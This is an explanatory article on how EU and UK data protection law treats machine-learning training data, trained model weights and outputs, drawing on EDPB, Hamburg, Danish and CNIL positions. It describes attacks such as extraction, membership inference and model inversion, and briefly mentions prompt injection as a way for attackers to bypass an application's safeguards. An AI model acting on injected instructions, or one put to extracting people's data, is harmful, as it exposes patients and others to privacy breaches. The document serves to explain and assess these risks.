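# How data protection law treats training data, trained models and model outputs

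## The three points where a learning system can expose personal data

Data protection law sets rules for organisations that handle information about people. In the European Union the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a very similar version when it left the Union. Many of the GDPR's rules are easiest to apply to files and databases, where a clerk can find a person's entry and correct or delete it, and are harder to apply to machine learning.

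A machine-learning system can expose personal data at three points: the training data, the trained model and the model's outputs. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs agree well enough with the examples in the training data. The model consists of these numbers and the structure of the calculation that uses them. Few people doubt that the GDPR covers a training set of medical records, or an output that names a patient and gives her diagnosis. It is harder to say whether the GDPR covers the model, because a model usually contains no entry about anyone but can still, in some cases, produce such an output.

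### One patient's record

Suppose a hospital wants to predict when each patient will go home, an example the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses in its guidance on AI. One patient is a woman with a broken hip. Her file holds her name, age, diagnoses, medication and dates of admission and discharge.

At first only ward staff and the records department can read the woman's file. Then the project starts making copies. The ICO says that machine-learning teams take large datasets out of their original setting and store them in several formats and places, sometimes with other companies, which makes the data harder to keep track of. The people who can read the file now include the hospital's data scientists, any contractor who cleans the data, the administrators of a cloud service and anyone who breaks into one of the copies. Attackers can also get in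 through flaws in the software. The ICO cites a study in which the most popular development frameworks had as many as 887,000 lines of code and relied on 137 outside packages. It also describes a type of flaw, found in the NumPy library in January 2019, that lets an attacker run malicious code disguised as training data. All of these people see the file much as the hospital wrote it, unless the hospital has first removed or coded the identifying parts.

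The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators, the supervisory authorities, agree common guidance, describes a simple neural network in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) as layers of nodes with weighted connections between them. During training, the procedure feeds in the woman's details, compares the predicted discharge date with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next patient. The trained model has no separate record for her.

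The weights are only numbers, but anyone who holds them can run the model on any input as often as they like and inspect every intermediate value, which security researchers call white-box access. The holders may be the hospital, its cloud host, a software company that buys the model or, if the hospital publishes it, anyone. *ML Privacy Meter* (Murakonda and Shokri, 2020) adds the aggregator in federated learning, where each participant keeps its own data and sends only model updates.

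Some models contain records from their training data. A k-nearest-neighbours model stores its training cases and answers a query by looking up the most similar ones. Support vector machines also keep some of their training examples. If a hospital sold such a model trained on patient records, the buyer would receive patients' data and could read them without attacking the model. The ICO treats such a sale as a transfer of personal data.

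Once the model is in service, a doctor enters a new patient's details and receives a predicted discharge date, perhaps with a confidence score. The doctor, or an intruder with the doctor's password, has black-box access, which means they can submit queries and see the answers but cannot see the weights. What they can learn about the woman with the broken hip depends on how training on her file changed the model's answers. In a discharge predictor, the only trace may be unusual confidence about patients exactly like her. If the hospital has trained a language model on its clinical notes, that model's answers can include a sentence from her file.

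The doctor's query also brings personal data into the system at this point, because it contains the new patient's details, which the operator of the service can see. The application around the model adds risks that remain even if the training data are clean and the model is secure. GovTech Singapore's *Identifying Privacy Risks*, part of a guide for engineers in the Singapore government, gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into the model's input to bypass the application's safeguards.

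### The legal terms

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The EDPB reads "any information" broadly. Information can relate to someone even when its encoding hides the connection, as in a format only a machine can read.

Recital 26, one of the numbered explanations that precede the GDPR's articles, sets out the test for whether a person is identifiable. A person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", judged by objective factors such as cost, time, the available technology and the direction in which that technology is developing. Deleting the woman's name from the training set is therefore not enough to make her data anonymous, since a neighbour who knows her age and the day she broke her hip could pick out her row. Information that does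 not relate to an identifiable person is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. Anonymous data can later become personal data, because identification that was too expensive five years ago may now be affordable.

The definition of personal data may still change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that is not yet law, would revise parts of the GDPR. In October 2026, however, the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

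Processing means any operation on personal data, including collection, copying, storage, use, disclosure and deletion. Training on patient files is processing, and so is making a prediction about a named patient. Storing the model's weights is processing only if the weights are personal data.

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for compliance. A processor acts on the controller's behalf, and the people to whom the data relate are the data subjects. In the example, the hospital is a controller and its cloud host is a processor, but the host becomes a controller too if it starts to use the files for a purpose of its own. Engineers often use other terms, which do not match the legal ones exactly. *Preserving data privacy in machine learning systems* (El Mestari, Lenzini and Demirci, 2024) uses "data owners" and "computation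 parties", and explains that a data owner can be a controller. The "owner" of the woman's file in the technical literature may therefore be the hospital. A method that hides one hospital's data from another does not by itself protect the patients of either.

Every processing operation needs a legal ground under Article 6(1): consent, a contract, a legal obligation, vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests. The EDPB stresses that no ground ranks above another. Health data are a special category, so the hospital also needs an exception under Article 9. The ground that covers the woman's treatment does not automatically cover training on her file, since training may be a separate activity with a separate purpose.

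Data minimisation limits the controller to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. The discharge model does not need names, but it may well need data from thousands of patients. The ICO explains that overfitting, in which a model follows the details of its examples too closely, can come from too many features or too few examples. Dropping irrelevant columns therefore reduces both the data the hospital collects and the risk of leakage. Dropping patients reduces the number of people in the data, but the model may then fit the remaining ones more closely.

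Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means the controller must build safeguards into a system when planning the processing and maintain them while it continues. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Protection by Process* (2019) was an early application of this duty to machine learning. It links each stage of a model's life cycle to the ways the model can fail and the controls that address them. A controller must consider the state of the art, but the ICO says in *How can PETs help with data protection compliance* that organisations need not adopt the newest privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). It adds that they may consider cost when choosing among PETs, although cost does not justify having none.

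Article 35 obliges a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Murakonda and Shokri write as though every machine-learning project on personal data must have one. The EDPB ties the duty to likely high risk, though a model trained on hospital records would be hard to place below that threshold. Murakonda and Shokri argue more persuasively that assessors usually look for break-ins and unauthorised access, and so miss what a model can reveal through its predictions and parameters to people who are allowed to use it. Their software runs attacks on a finished model and gives each training record a risk score, which a controller can include in the assessment.

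### How training data come back out

Four terms from security research recur throughout the legal argument.

*Memorisation* occurs when a model's weights retain particular training examples as well as the general patterns those examples share. Overfitting is one cause, but avoiding it does not remove the risk.

*Extraction* is the recovery of training data from a model's weights or answers. When a generative model repeats training data in an answer, whether or not anyone was trying to obtain the data, this is usually called *regurgitation*.

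*Membership inference* is an attempt to determine whether a person's record was in the training data, often from a model's unusual confidence about that person. Even if the attacker learns nothing written in the record, membership alone can be sensitive, for example when every record came from an HIV clinic.

*Model inversion* uses a model's outputs to infer facts about the people in its training data. An attacker who knows a patient's age may use a dosage model to infer her genetic markers. Another may adjust an artificial image until a face-recognition system matches it to a named person with high confidence.

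### Where the threefold framing comes from

"Data, model and output protection" is an analytic framing, not a GDPR term. The GDPR imposes duties on those who process personal data at any stage. The framing is useful because different people have access at each point and different safeguards work there. The three points are not separate legal regimes, but whether and how the GDPR applies varies between them.

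No one person seems to have coined the phrase, and the idea developed over several publications. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) focused on training data and treated the inputs a system receives in use separately. It also proposed access controls for the raw data and, more tentatively, for the trained models. In *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that a model vulnerable to attack is a set of personal data as well as a commercial product, which made the model a legal object in its own right. In *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2019), engineers at Fast Forward Labs found privacy concerns at each of three steps: extracting features from raw data, training a model on them and publishing the model.

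Other authors took up a four-part scheme. Thaine and Penn's *Perfectly Privacy-Preserving AI*, presented at a workshop in February 2020, set out "four pillars". Private AI's *The Four Pillars of Privacy-Preserving AI* names them as training data privacy, input privacy (the privacy of what a user submits), output privacy and model privacy. *Evaluating Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Critical Infrastructures* (2021) lists the same four and adds that a single technique often covers only some of them. The nearest official parallel to the threefold version is GovTech Singapore's guide, which has a data layer, a model layer and an application layer.

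Regulators more often use two terms, input privacy and output privacy. Input privacy, as the ICO defines it, means that the party processing personal information cannot see it or any intermediate result, or work out the inputs from side effects such as timing. Output privacy means a lower risk that someone can obtain or infer personal information from the result. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes both terms from Trask and colleagues (2020) and applies them to language models. Statistical offices have long divided their work in a similar way. They keep census returns confidential, and before they publish a table they check how much it reveals about the people who filled in the returns, accepting that a useful table always reveals something about its inputs.

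The distinction between input and output privacy has no separate category for the trained model. The model is the output of training, so it falls under output privacy, but it is also used to produce answers. Its weights and its answers are therefore grouped together, even though a hospital can restrict access to the weights while leaving the answers open to every customer. The distinction does show the limits of local storage. *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (2021) explains that a hospital that keeps its files on site and shares only model updates controls access to the files but not what others can infer from the model.

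Some of the terms also have more than one meaning, which makes it easy to misread a claim of protection. *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) restates the four pillars and recommends encryption methods and federated learning for output privacy. Encryption can hide an answer from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't limit what the recipient can learn from the answer, so a system could provide output privacy in this sense and not in the ICO's. "Model protection" also has two meanings. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) treats the model as intellectual property and aims to stop thieves from copying it. Keeping the model secret also blocks white-box attacks on the patients' data, but its purpose is to protect the developer. If the developer later publishes the weights, it loses only a trade secret, while the patients' data is exposed to those attacks.

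The EDPB comes close to the threefold division without using its terms. It formally separates a development phase, which runs up to deployment, from a deployment phase. When it asks whether a model is anonymous, it separately considers the risk that someone extracts personal data directly from the model and the risk that someone obtains them, on purpose or by accident, by querying it. By extraction it mainly means work on the model itself with little or no use of the query interface. Security researchers use the word more broadly, to include collecting data from a model's answers. The EDPB's list of design choices for regulators to examine matches the threefold division more closely. It covers the selection of sources, the preparation of data, the training method and measures on outputs, and the EDPB notes that output measures may not reduce the risk of direct extraction.

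### Three groups of people

The three points of exposure affect different people. The woman with the broken hip is in the training data, so memorisation and the attacks that exploit it threaten her even if she never uses the system or knows that it exists. The training data can also include people who have never been to the hospital, such as her sister, if the woman's file records that the sister has epilepsy.

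People who use the system face a different risk, because their data enter through the query. Deleting the training set or training more carefully does not protect them. Their risk depends on whether the operator stores their queries, who can read them, and whether they are used in the next round of training or appear in another customer's answer. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* observes that a system may not need to store such inputs. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, distinguish memorisation, where the exposed data come from training, from disclosure, where the model reveals data that someone entered during use. They grade memorisation as more severe because in disclosure the user supplied the data and has some awareness of the exposure. That reasoning works for a man who types in his own symptoms, but it is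 weaker for the hospital, because the doctor enters the data and the patient bears the consequences.

A learning system can also expose third parties, people who neither supplied training data nor use the system but about whom it makes statements. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) explains why they are hard to protect. If a model has captured a correlation between age, medication and a certain illness, anyone who knows a man's age and medication can infer that he probably has the illness. Developers can't remove his file because it was never in the training set, and the correlation holds for the whole population whichever sample they used. A language model can also make a false statement about a named person. The European Data Protection Board counts inaccurate, statistically inferred information among the personal data that a model may yield.

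The law protects the three groups in different ways. The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous concerns only the people whose data went into training. The hospital could still use an anonymous model to predict a named man's illness, and it would then be processing personal data about him, with all the duties that follow. The EDPB takes the same view of data collected in use, so the GDPR applies when a controller processes personal data while deploying a model it has made anonymous.

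### The disputes

Whether a trained model itself contains personal data is the oldest of the open questions. The Irish supervisory authority put it to the EDPB in September 2024 and reported that the national authorities had no harmonised position. One view is that weights are only statistics and hold no personal data. Another is that weights can be personal data if someone can extract people's details from them, and a third is that the same weights can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The answer affects, among other things, whether a person can demand erasure from a model and whether a company that downloads one takes on a controller's duties.

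A second dispute concerns the legal ground for training. It arises whether or not the weights count as personal data, because collecting personal data and training on it already counts as processing. Developers who gather text from the web cannot realistically ask everyone whose data it contains for consent, so most of the argument is about legitimate interest and the special-category data collected with the rest.

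Technical safeguards may not be enough to satisfy the law. Engineers can limit how much any one record affects a model, leave the data with their holders or filter the model's answers, and each method gives a specific kind of guarantee against a specific attacker. The legal tests use different terms, such as "reasonably likely", "appropriate" and "necessary". The ICO tells organisations that privacy-enhancing technologies are no "silver bullet" and that the processing must still be lawful, fair and transparent. The EDPB lists differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what one record can change, among the measures that count towards anonymity, but says that no measure on its list is conclusive.

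## The case that a trained model holds no personal data

The view that weights are only statistics has had official backing. The most detailed argument for it is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by the city of Hamburg's supervisory authority, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI). The paper covers only large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece.

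Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, had taken a similar position on models in general in October 2023, in guidance on how public bodies may use AI. Its clear starting point was that a model is only the result of processing personal data, just as a statistical report contains conclusions and totals but no individual's record. The passage appears in Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataansvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a memo by the Danish government's law firm advising state bodies on Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

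### From text to weights

HmbBfDI begins by separating the model from the system around it, and its argument concerns only the model. A chatbot such as ChatGPT also has a user interface, input and output filters, and often a search step that adds text from a database to the user's question. If that database contains customer files, the system contains personal data even if the model does not.

Before training, a program called a tokeniser splits every text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list, usually of several tens of thousands. Tokens are mostly shorter than words and longer than single letters. In the authority's example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes eight tokens: M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and the full stop. Each token then becomes a number. None of the tokens is specific to Mia Müller. The token "ogen" also ends *personenbezogen*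 ("relating to a person"), and "gel" followed by "b" makes *gelb* ("yellow").

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Suppose a toy model predicts each token only from the one before it, and its training text contains "Mü" 100 times, followed 80 times by "ller" and 20 times by "he" (as in *Mühe*, "effort"). After training, the model gives "ller" a probability of 0.800. Adding the sentence about Mia Müller raises the count to 81 out of 101 and the probability to 0.802. Her sentence has changed the probability, but nobody could work back from 0.802 to her.

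A real language model has no table of such probabilities. It calculates each one from billions of weights, and each weight contributes to many predictions. HmbBfDI calls the learned relationships "embeddings", a word engineers usually reserve for the numbers that represent each token. It describes them as abstractions from the training texts as a whole and says they no longer contain references to particular people.

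To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. HmbBfDI therefore regards an answer that names Mia Müller as a new composition rather than a record retrieved from a database. It adds that nobody can ever fully reconstruct the training set from the model.

### From weights to the legal definition

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as information "relating to" an identified or identifiable person. HmbBfDI lists items that the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, examination answers, vehicle identification numbers and the code in which online advertisers record a user's consent choices. Each can be linked to a particular person. A vehicle identification number, for example, identifies one car and through it the owner. The token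 "ller" has no such link, and its high probability after "Mü" reflects how German is written.

If this is right, the identifiability test in Recital 26 does not apply. When information relates to no one, there is nobody to identify, however skilled or well funded an attacker is. HmbBfDI draws this conclusion explicitly. Its discussion of extraction is a second argument for readers who do not accept the first.

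### What follows in practice

The paper opens with three theses. The first is that storing a language model is not processing, so a company that keeps one on its own server does nothing that data protection law regulates until someone uses it. The second is that training on personal data must comply fully with the GDPR, as must fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model on an organisation's own data), but a breach at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful. The third is that rights of access, correction and erasure apply to a system's inputs and outputs but cannot apply to the model itself.

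HmbBfDI illustrates the limit on rights with the example of a person who types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets false information back. This person can demand access, correction and, where the conditions are met, erasure, at least for the input and the output. The company might respond with a filter that blocks the false answer, which would leave the weights that produced it unchanged.

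This view appeals because it makes each organisation's duties clear. In the hospital example, the hospital answers for training on patients' files, and a clinic that later uses the model answers for the patient details it enters and the predictions it gets. The model itself can pass between them as freely as any other software. HmbBfDI still tells organisations to guard against extraction by using the developer's safeguards and adding their own filters, and to keep personal data in fine-tuning sets to a minimum.

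In January 2024, as Kammeradvokaten recounts, the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, told Sønderborg Municipality that its base language model was not in itself personal data and that data protection law did not prevent the council from publishing it. Sønderborg and other councils were developing language models to help staff with requests for public documents, by finding names, identity numbers and other details that staff might have to remove. The training data came from Danish councils' websites and included employees' names, telephone numbers and the minutes of council meetings. Datatilsynet added that the council should secure the model or take it offline if it learned of attacks that re-identified people from the training data.

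Treating a model's weights as personal data would be onerous. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that every upload, download and transfer of a model would then need a legal ground. Kammeradvokaten warns that requiring every buyer to verify how the developer gathered its data would in effect rule out the use of large language models. But Nolte and colleagues, who reject the Hamburg view, argue that difficulty in applying a law does not decide whether it applies. That seems right, since the burden is a reason for legislators to amend the GDPR but is not evidence of what the weights contain.

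### Encoded data and recovered text

Nolte and colleagues first respond that information can be personal data even when it is stored as model weights, just as a photograph of a face is personal data although nobody can read the person's features from the bytes of a JPEG file. HmbBfDI had already rejected a comparison with encryption. Encryption pairs each plain text with exactly one coded text, so the right key restores everything, while no key restores the training data from a model. That difference is real, but it does not show that a model holds no personal data. A JPEG also permanently discards detail, and data protection law does not depend on whether someone can restore the whole collection. One recovered sentence about Mia Müller would be enough to concern her.

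The point about tokens has a similar weakness. The individual letters in a patient's paper file identify nobody either, because the information lies in their order. The argument therefore depends on whether the weights preserve enough of that order to rebuild a particular sentence. Kammeradvokaten likewise argues that splitting text into tokens does not settle the question if a user can, with high probability, get the pieces reassembled into information about a particular person.

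The toy model can show when that happens. If it looks back at five tokens instead of one, and "Mia Müller hat" occurs only once in the training text, a model that fits this text closely will give "gel" a probability near 1 after those words, and then do the same for "ogen". Those two probabilities come from one sentence about one woman, and together they are enough to reproduce it. Real language models look back over thousands of tokens, but they also share their weights among all contexts, which blurs most of what appeared only once in training. The Hamburg argument therefore holds for patterns that many texts have in common, but fails for any sequence that the model has learned as a whole.

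The legal half of the argument also has a difficulty. In *Nowak*, the 2017 judgment on examination answers, the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or effect links it to them. HmbBfDI looks for a "targeted association", which is close to a test of purpose alone. Weights that reliably produce a true statement about a named person could relate to that person by content or effect, even though no one designed them as an identifier.

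Nolte and colleagues object to the Danish comparison because a statistical report does not answer questions about a name typed into it. They add that a statement can be personal data even if it is partly wrong. They also experimented on GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters, which completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Trump". They then edited the weights to change the answer to "Macron". The model still gave its old answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower, but a differently worded question about the president still produced "Trump". So a fact about a person can be stored in the weights specifically enough for someone to alter it, though not in one place where it could be deleted. They chose a president to avoid exposing anyone less known. But models most easily retain facts that many web pages repeat, so the experiment does not show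 that the same holds for a private person.

Both authorities accept that attackers have sometimes extracted training data from models. HmbBfDI responds by citing the Court's 2016 *Breyer* judgment, under which a means of identification counts only if it is not prohibited by law and does not take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. It argues that extraction mostly requires targeted attacks, which take expertise that ordinary users lack. The attacker also needs the original training data, which developers rarely publish in full, to tell recovered text from invented text. One research team put the cost of an attack at 200 dollars, but HmbBfDI replies that this covered only 25 million queries, not the researchers' time and skill or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Developers also tend to fix the weaknesses that such attacks reveal, and HmbBfDI cannot rule out that breaking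 through their safeguards is an offence under the German Criminal Code. A model may also produce a sentence that matches its training data by coincidence.

Coincidence is a good explanation for "Mia Müller has lied", which combines a common name with a common verb, but a poor one for a long passage or for the right telephone number beside an unusual name. A researcher who wants to prove memorisation does need the training data, but somebody who asks a chatbot for a former partner's address can check the answer by visiting it. The criminal-law argument is much weaker when the developer has published the weights, because people who download them may have no safeguard to overcome.

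The remaining question is how much effort extraction takes. Pesch, a law professor, disputes HmbBfDI's account of the facts in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner. HmbBfDI mentions successful extraction only from fine-tuned models. According to Pesch, researchers have extracted training data, some of it personal, from all relevant pre-trained language models, and a chatbot user can sometimes do it with a question that begins "Who is". Pesch says the general claim that extraction is especially unlikely or difficult is false and also ignores future methods. Future methods count under Recital 26, so the second objection would stand even if HmbBfDI had been right about the attacks of 2024. Pesch does concede that a model from which someone could extract personal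 data may still be anonymous, if identification is not reasonably likely. On that reading, whether a model is anonymous depends on the particular model and who has access to it, and a categorical rule in either direction is wrong.

The two authorities' practical advice is hard to reconcile with their theory. Datatilsynet says that a successful attack on a model may be a personal data breach. HmbBfDI wants safeguards against extraction, although it doubts in a footnote that the extracted records would be personal data. If a model holds no personal data, it is hard to explain what such an attack would disclose.

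### Whether the two authorities still hold the view

Other regulators disagreed early. Baden-Württemberg's authority revised its paper on AI in October 2024, and A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports the authority's view that a person may be identifiable even when the data is encoded as numbers. In December 2024 the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous.

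Hamburg did not change its position immediately. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), restated the three theses with their reasoning, maintained that extraction currently takes a disproportionate effort, and described the EDPB's opinion as only a provisional end to the debate. Later in 2025, at the hearing in a Cologne case about Meta's plans for AI training, the authority expressly abandoned its view, according to two independent sources whom Pesch cites without naming them. The next annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), is firmer evidence of the change. In it the authority states that it now applies the EDPB's requirements, and it writes of its theses in the past tense, as an early contribution to the discussion. It explains that in them it treated the model as an engine and the AI system as the vehicle, and looked for the risks mainly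 in the vehicle. In its supervisory work, Hamburg has therefore dropped the claim that language models never contain personal data.

There is no comparable sign from Denmark. In October 2025 the law firm Kammeradvokaten still presented the Sønderborg opinion as Datatilsynet's practice and cited no later decision that departs from it. The firm endorsed the comparison with a statistical report as a starting point for AI models in general, but would qualify it for large language models because their weights can reproduce personal data. It expects that the courts would most likely find personal data in the models behind Copilot, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

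## The case that a trained model can be personal data

Six years before Hamburg published its theses, Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that Remember* that someone who holds a model can sometimes work back from it to the records it was trained on. Unlike Hamburg, they thought that data protection law probably covers such models.

### The argument from attacks

Their set-up needs two datasets that overlap. Suppose the hospital trains its discharge model on patients' files, and an insurer has files on its own customers, some of whom were patients. The insurer then gets a copy of the model or access to it through a query service. It can use model inversion to estimate details that only the hospital recorded, such as a diagnosis, and membership inference to find out which of its customers were in the training data.

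A model that has learned real medical correlations lets the insurer guess something about anybody, so a correct guess does not show that the model holds a patient's data. Veale, Binns and Edwards therefore require the estimates to be more accurate for people in the training set than for people outside it. If the insurer guesses a genetic marker correctly for 60 per cent of the customers who were never patients and 75 per cent of those who were, the 60 per cent reflects a medical correlation and the extra 15 points come from the patients' own records. The distinction matters for one of their main examples, in which researchers inferred genetic markers from a model for dosing an anticoagulant, because some critics thought that study showed no privacy breach. A stronger example is an attack that rebuilt faces from a face-recognition system well enough for skilled online workers to pick the right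 person from a line-up 95 per cent of the time.

The legal argument starts from pseudonymised data, such as a patient file in which a code replaces each name. The GDPR treats this as personal data because whoever has the key to the codes can restore the names. Veale, Binns and Edwards compare the model to the coded file and the insurer's customer list to the key. If one organisation has both, they argue, the model is personal data too. For cases where two organisations have them, they rely on *Breyer*, in which the Court of Justice held that one organisation need not hold all the information needed to identify someone. For membership inference they rely on *Nowak*, because the Court's reading of "any information" is wide enough to include the mere fact that a person's record was in a training set.

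The comparison with a coded file is loose. A coded file has a row for every patient, and the key re-identifies all of them, while an inverted model gives estimates for only some patients, and some of those estimates are wrong. But the argument does not depend on the comparison, because the test in Recital 26 applies directly to whatever an attacker can recover.

Veale, Binns and Edwards say that their claim about invertible models would probably hold even under a narrower definition of personal data. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova had warned that the Court's definition was becoming so broad that even weather data could be personal data if a smart city used them to profile residents. On that reading, any model that affects people might qualify. Veale, Binns and Edwards take no side on Purtova's point.

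They also saw limits to the claim. In 2018 they knew of no attack outside research and were unsure how well the attacks would work in practice. They expected that many models used for harmful profiling would not be vulnerable, so the people profiled would gain nothing. A regulator or patient who suspected a leak would struggle to prove it without a companion dataset like the insurer's. Their most serious reservation was that it would be "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw. They described the idea as a regulatory experiment, "far from advisable" as a foundation for governing algorithms.

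### The European Data Protection Board's test

In 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), which cites the 2018 paper among its evidence, the EDPB answered that it does not always do so, and divided models into two groups.

Some models are designed to provide information about the people in their training data. The EDPB's examples are a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that voice, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. These models cannot be anonymous, so there is no need to test how hard it would be to extract the data.

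Most models have other purposes, and whether they are personal data depends on what information someone could extract from them. The EDPB says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, meaning that the weights represent the information mathematically even though they look nothing like the original record. In the previous section's toy model, two probabilities near 1 were enough to rebuild the sentence about Mia Müller. If anyone could obtain such information by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous.

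The EDPB turns this into a two-part test. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. This must hold "for any data subject", so a low average likelihood is not enough. If attackers could recover nothing about 99,999 of the hospital's patients but could reliably recover the diagnosis of the one patient with a very rare disease, the model would fail. The EDPB takes the word "insignificant" from the Court's judgments in *Breyer* and in a 2024 case against the European Commission, and attaches no number to it.

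To decide which means are reasonably likely, an authority looks at objective factors, of which the EDPB lists five:

- the characteristics of the training data, the model and the training procedure, such as how unusual the woman with the broken hip is among the patients;
- the context in which the developer releases or uses the model, including limits on access and legal safeguards;
- the additional information that would allow identification and that a given person may have, such as the insurer's customer file;
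- the cost and time that person would need to obtain the additional information;
- the technology available at the time, and how it is developing.

The fourth factor concerns the cost and time needed to obtain the extra information, while Hamburg's argument was mainly about the effort needed to carry out the attack. Recital 26 covers both, since it refers to the cost and time of identification as a whole, and the EDPB's list of factors is open-ended.

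The authority must consider possible attacks by the controller, by other people who might use the model, and by third parties who were never meant to have it but could reasonably gain access. It must also consider direct access to the weights, even if the developer intends to offer only a chat window. The conclusion can differ between a public model, open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods, and an internal model that only employees can use. The hospital could therefore need less testing for a discharge predictor on its own network than for the same predictor on a download site, but it would still have to show that it had assessed the risk, including the risk of a leak.

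The EDPB also refers authorities to a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, under which data may count as anonymous if nobody can single out a person in the dataset, link two records about the same person, or infer information about someone. If a dataset fails any of these three criteria, the authority has to evaluate the risk of identification thoroughly. Because researchers have shown that extraction and inference are possible, the EDPB considers that models are very likely to need this evaluation. The controller also has to support its claim that a model is anonymous with evidence. If its documents do not allow the authority to confirm that it took effective measures, the authority may find that the controller has breached its duty of accountability.

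This test is hard for a general-purpose chatbot to pass. Public figures are data subjects too, so a chatbot that correctly answers questions about a minister's career provides personal data from its training. The likelihood of obtaining that data through a query is not insignificant, and the test has no exception for well-known people. Read literally, the test means that almost no general-purpose language model would count as anonymous, although the EDPB leaves each model to case-by-case assessment. A discharge predictor, which returns a number of days, is much more likely to pass.

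### The French method for applying the test

France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, has given providers a procedure for determining whether a trained model is personal data. It first published the guidance on 22 July 2025 (Bouguettaya, *France*), and an English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, followed in January 2026.

Anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model. This will usually be the provider, because it chooses the training data and the model's purpose. If the provider concludes that the GDPR does not apply, it must be able to show an authority why the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant. If the model is anonymous, systems that rely only on it are also outside the GDPR as far as the model's contents are concerned.

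In most cases the provider must also attack its own model. The CNIL lists warning signs that help providers decide when this is necessary. Some concern the data, such as names, exact addresses, duplicates or rare records. Others concern the training, such as overfitting, a large number of parameters for the volume of data, fine-tuning on personal data, or the lack of a formal guarantee such as differential privacy. It is also a warning sign if the model generates text or images, or if researchers have successfully attacked similar models. A single sign can be enough to make an attack necessary, but the absence of all of them doesn't prove that it is unnecessary.

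The CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer in people exposed to air pollution, trained on data that include few patients from some areas. An attacker could use the model's scores to work out whether one of those patients has cancer, so the rare records alone are reason enough to test the model. In another example, a neural network learns to recognise household appliances from electricity consumption. If only a few homes in the data have a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes than about others, which reveals that they took part in the data collection.

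The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital trains a language model on public text, then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries recover personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital may stop there, but it must then assume that the reports are as easy to extract as the public text. Or it may continue with harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. The safeguards it must provide depend on what someone could extract, so it may need fewer of them after further testing. Under the French approach, testing therefore shows how likely extraction is for each type of data, as well as whether the model counts as personal data.

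Even if a model is not anonymous, the CNIL accepts that the use of a system built around it may fall outside the GDPR if safeguards make the likelihood of re-identification insignificant. Users must have no reasonably likely way to reach or reconstruct the model. The provider can also restrict who may use the system, alter its outputs, and log or block suspicious activity. The CNIL always requires attack tests for such systems. It says contracts and access limits help but do not replace anonymisation, and it recommends that the provider give users enough documentation to check that the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant.

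The exemption covers use of the system but does not change the status of the weights. If a clinic uses the hospital's language model through a well-protected service, the clinic may not be processing the personal data inside the model, but the hospital still is, because it has the weights on its server. This fits the EDPB's insistence on considering direct access. It also means that the same weights already have different legal consequences for different organisations, which is the idea behind the relative view of identifiability.

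An analysis that finds a model anonymous can turn out to be wrong, so the CNIL tells providers to repeat it as attack methods improve. If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider must consider whether this is a data breach, which it may have to report within 72 hours. A provider that tested properly and could not have foreseen the new attack is not necessarily at fault. In serious cases, however, the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

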